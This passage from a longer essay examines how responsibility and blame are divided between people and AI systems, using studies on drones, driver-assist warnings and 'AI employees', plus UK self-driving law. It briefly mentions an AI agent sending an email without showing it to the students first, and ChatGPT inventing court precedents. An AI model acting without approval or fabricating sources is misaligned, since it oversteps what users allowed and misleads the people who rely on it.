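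Having a choice also affects how responsible people feel. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible responses, and an AI system left one, two, four or all six available. People with only one available response felt less responsible for a crash than the others did. Among the others, the number of options made no significant difference.

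In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever participants did, yet those with a choice felt more responsible. Narrowing six options to two also did not make their decisions significantly more accurate. A designer could therefore make users feel responsible by adding a second option that does not improve safety. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". A cooperative assistant that offers two plans could create the same false sense of responsibility if both are bad.

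### Whom observers blame

People who judge an accident from the outside seem to treat AI differently from other equipment. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, gave 746 people a short story about a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility while a car with right of way approaches. The driver has an AI assistant that warns by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The versions of the story differed in the type of warning, whether the assistant was on, and whether the driver crashed. Each participant read one version and rated, from −100 to 100, how far they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible. Another 194 people read the crash story with an ordinary warning device instead.

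| Effect of the device being on | Driver's rating | Device's rating |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant, crash | −28 | +47 |
| AI assistant, crash avoided | −43 | +137 |
| Ordinary device, crash | −17 | −14 |

Participants mostly described the AI assistant as a tool, yet they held it more responsible when it was on. Its responsibility ratings rose by 47 points after a crash (about 0.95 standard deviations, a large effect) and by 137 points when the driver avoided the crash (about 3.5 standard deviations). Participants therefore gave the AI much more credit than blame. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference, so a human-sounding voice doesn't explain the result.

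The blame was modest in absolute terms. After a crash with the assistant on, the driver's average rating was 28 points lower than with it off, and the assistant's was 68 points below the driver's. Since no rating could exceed 100, the assistant's average was at most about 4, which is close to neutral. The driver's rating also fell by 17 points with the ordinary device. Longin and colleagues count this as no effect, but 17 is not very far from 28. Their evidence that people hold an AI device more responsible is therefore stronger than their evidence that the AI relieves the driver.

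Other work suggests that blame depends more on conduct than on whether the agent is a human or a machine. Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame*, asked 628 people about accidents in driving, medicine and the military. People blamed whichever party had broken a norm, human or machine, and the more they blamed one party, the less they blamed the other. If that holds more widely, a clear division of work would give observers a norm to judge by. They might blame the car if it had agreed to watch the truck and failed to. Nobody seems to have tested this with a negotiated agreement.

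### The "AI employee"

Some companies now give AI agents a job title and a place on the organisation chart, which amounts to announcing a division of work without negotiating it. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation already lists AI agents on its chart.

In the experiment that followed, 813 managers had 20 minutes to check five documents that contained deliberate errors. They were told that the drafts came from an AI tool they had used, an AI employee named ALEX-3 whom they supervised, or a human employee named Alex. The same five documents were used with all three descriptions. Across the whole sample, the description had no significant effect on any main outcome.

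The effects appeared only among managers whose organisation charts already included AI agents. In this group, managers who believed an AI employee had written the drafts scored about 16% lower for accuracy than those who believed they had used a tool. They were also more likely to ask for another review (72% compared with 50%), although an unnecessary request would cost them money. They assigned themselves about 42% of the accountability, compared with 51% in the tool group, and assigned the AI about 27%, compared with 19%.

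A business has good reason to worry about this combination, since the managers checked less well and felt less accountable, and the AI can't be disciplined for the errors. As one manager told the researchers, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology". But if 23% of the 813 managers belonged to this group, only about 60 of them saw each description. Ragnar Heil notes, in his account of a later version of the paper, also titled *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, that this split was not the main comparison the researchers had registered in advance. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports 18% fewer errors found but doesn't mention the subgroup, which makes the finding look much firmer than it is.

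The managers didn't treat the AI employee as they treated the human one, so the word "employee" alone doesn't explain the effects. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment with managers who had negotiated the division of work themselves. They might check more carefully because they knew exactly which part was theirs, or less carefully because they felt they had handed the rest over.

### What people want to keep

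Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. The survey covered 45 tasks an AI agent might do, spread across nine areas of life. Each person rated one task from each area, so each task received about 58 ratings. People were most willing to delegate communication and travel tasks, and less willing to delegate tasks involving mental health, physical health and professional work.

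Respondents preferred more automation if they trusted the agent, had used AI for that task before, or expected to save money, and less if they thought automation would make the activity less fulfilling. Privacy worries varied widely between tasks but did not predict the preference for automation once the analysis included the other factors. These are correlations among answers to hypothetical questions, and people may choose differently with a real agent and real money.

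In their written answers, many people wanted an agent to do much of the work while they stayed involved, supervised it or made the final decision. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people decide separately about who carries out a task, who leads it and who has the final say. This finding suits a cooperative assistant better than a single scale from manual to automatic, and it supports the students' reaction to an agent that sent an email without showing it to them first.

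But having the final say can give people less influence than they expect. A traveller who accepts 99 of 100 itineraries has complete authority over each trip but, by Douer and Meyer's measure, perhaps only an 8% share in determining where they go. That may be satisfactory for a holiday, but for a medical decision, the patient would also need to know enough to recognise the one recommendation that should be refused.

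### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. A person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it and could have foreseen it. A machine that changes its own rules through learning may do something that neither its maker nor its user could control or foresee. The machine can't be responsible either, because it lacks the capacities of a moral agent. If it kills someone, there may therefore be nobody who is responsible for the death.

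Sven Nyholm replied that present AI systems act under human supervision, and that we should treat this as a kind of collaboration. Two people who act together can each be responsible for what they do jointly, so the human in a human–machine team could be responsible for the team's actions. This seems to favor cooperative assistants, because working with one would make a person responsible for their joint actions.

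In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler (2020) agrees that such machines act under supervision but denies that they collaborate. He thinks they can pursue goals but lack the capacities needed for acting together. He compares them to animals that people use as instruments. If a farmer sends a dog to drive sheep off a field and the dog chases them onto a road, we hold the farmer responsible without asking whether the two had a joint plan. The same reasoning would apply to a user who sends an AI agent to clear out a database.

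On Köhler's account, a user who negotiates with a machine remains as responsible as one who gives it orders, which seems right for most present-day agents. Calling the machine an instrument establishes that some person or company is responsible, but not which one. The comparison with animals doesn't settle this either, because a dog has no manufacturer that can alter it with an overnight update.

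### The moral crumple zone

When nobody works out who is responsible for what, the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for its failure, even if they had little control over it. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this person as being in a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the system and the company behind it. Elish drew on accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447. Boeing put the crews of the 737 MAX in a similar position by assuming that pilots would quickly diagnose a fault in a system missing from their manual.

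Some experiments support this. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports that people blame such drivers even for crashes they couldn't reasonably have avoided. Participants rated the responsibility of the driver, the car and the manufacturer separately, each on a scale from 0 to 100. They also rated how aware the driver would be and whether the driver could take control. In *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants judged the supervisor of a supervised AI system more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. They judged the other people and companies connected with the system less responsible when it was supervised. A company can therefore expect to take less of the blame if it appoints a supervisor, whether or not the supervisor can do anything.

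The idea needs some care, because the nearest person is sometimes at fault. A driver who promised to watch the road and fell asleep has failed at a task they could have done. To tell this driver from a scapegoat, investigators have to find out what the driver could see, how long they had to react and whether the controls would have responded. These questions concern knowledge and control, which *Owning Decisions* treats as preconditions of holding anyone accountable.

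### What a self-driving car's handover does in law

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which applies in Great Britain, bases accountability on how the driving is divided between the person and the car. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person watching the road in case they need to step in. A company, called the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for the car's ability to do this. While the car drives itself, the person at the controls is called the "user-in-charge".

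Imagine such a car approaching roadworks it can't handle. It issues a transition demand, which tells the user to take over within a set period. If that period is ten seconds, the position is roughly as follows:

| Moment | Who controls the car | Does the person commit any offence the car's driving involves? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving is off | The person | Yes |
| Self-driving is on | The car | No |
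| During the ten seconds | The car, until the person takes over | Only after taking over |
| After ten seconds without a response | The car, which must deal with the situation safely | Yes |

In the last row, the person becomes accountable again without having touched the wheel. The HAVEit researchers' car kept control until it had evidence that the driver had taken over, and the Act likewise requires the car to cope with a user who doesn't respond. But the user's legal immunity ends when the warning period does, even if they haven't responded. This ensures that someone is always accountable for the driving, but that person may not be controlling the car. How fair that is depends on whether the warning is clear and the period is long enough, and the Act requires both before a car can be authorised.

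If a self-driving car runs a red light, neither the user nor the car has committed a driving offence. The user's accountability doesn't simply pass to the company, but the regulator can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company also commits an offence if it hides important safety information. The user must still stay fit to take over and keep the car insured.

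The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 sets different rules for compensation. If a self-driving car causes an accident, its insurer pays the victims first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. Victims don't have to show that anyone foresaw what the software would do. This closes the responsibility gap for practical purposes, but it doesn't answer Matthias's question about moral responsibility.

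The government has planned to implement the 2024 Act in full in the second half of 2027, so on that timetable no private motorist has the new immunity in late 2026. Small pilots of taxi- and bus-like services were planned from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. Someone who uses adaptive cruise control, or even a system that lets them take their hands off the wheel, is still responsible for everything the car does. The Act will also make it an offence to market a car in a way likely to persuade people that it can drive itself when it isn't authorised to. This could stop some drivers from wrongly believing that they have handed over responsibility along with the driving.

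### Does negotiation move accountability?

Pressing the self-driving button in an authorised car transfers accountability as well as the task, because Parliament has given the press that legal effect and a company has accepted its part beforehand. In a car without authorisation, only the task is transferred. Similarly, an agreement that a user negotiates with any machine transfers responsibility for the task, but it transfers accountability only if a law, a contract or an employer has already determined who answers for each part.

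In *Cooperation After the Algorithm*, Codreanu (2026) gives the example of *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case in which a court penalised lawyers who had filed precedents invented by ChatGPT. The program had seemed helpful, but only the lawyers could suffer the consequences. Codreanu proposes that relying on AI makes sense only if its value exceeds the effort of using it plus the expected loss that the user bears.

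Suppose an AI system saves a lawyer £200 of work on a document, checking the result takes £50 of time, and there remains a 1% chance of an error that costs £20,000. The lawyer's expected gain is

200 − 50 − 0.01 × 20,000 = −£50

Negotiating with the system might reduce the 1% chance of an error, for example if the lawyer agrees to look up every precedent personally. It can't change who pays the £20,000, but a contract with the supplier can. If the supplier accepts half of any loss, the lawyer's expected gain becomes +£50, but the lawyer has less reason to check. If the chance of an error then rises to 2%, the lawyer's expected gain falls back to −£50, and the total expected loss doubles from £200 to £400. Moving accountability to the supplier is fairer when the supplier controls the risk, but it can make errors more likely.

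Negotiation can also increase the user's responsibility. A driver whose cruise control brakes unexpectedly at the slip road can plead ignorance, but one who read that the truck would probably merge and chose to overtake anyway had both knowledge and control. Holding that driver accountable would be reasonable if the message was accurate and came several seconds before the crash. If it came only half a second before, the manufacturer could use the driver's tap on "accept" to shift the blame, making the driver a new moral crumple zone. A record of the agreement therefore has to include what the machine disclosed and how long the user had to respond, because a record of consent alone would mostly protect the company.
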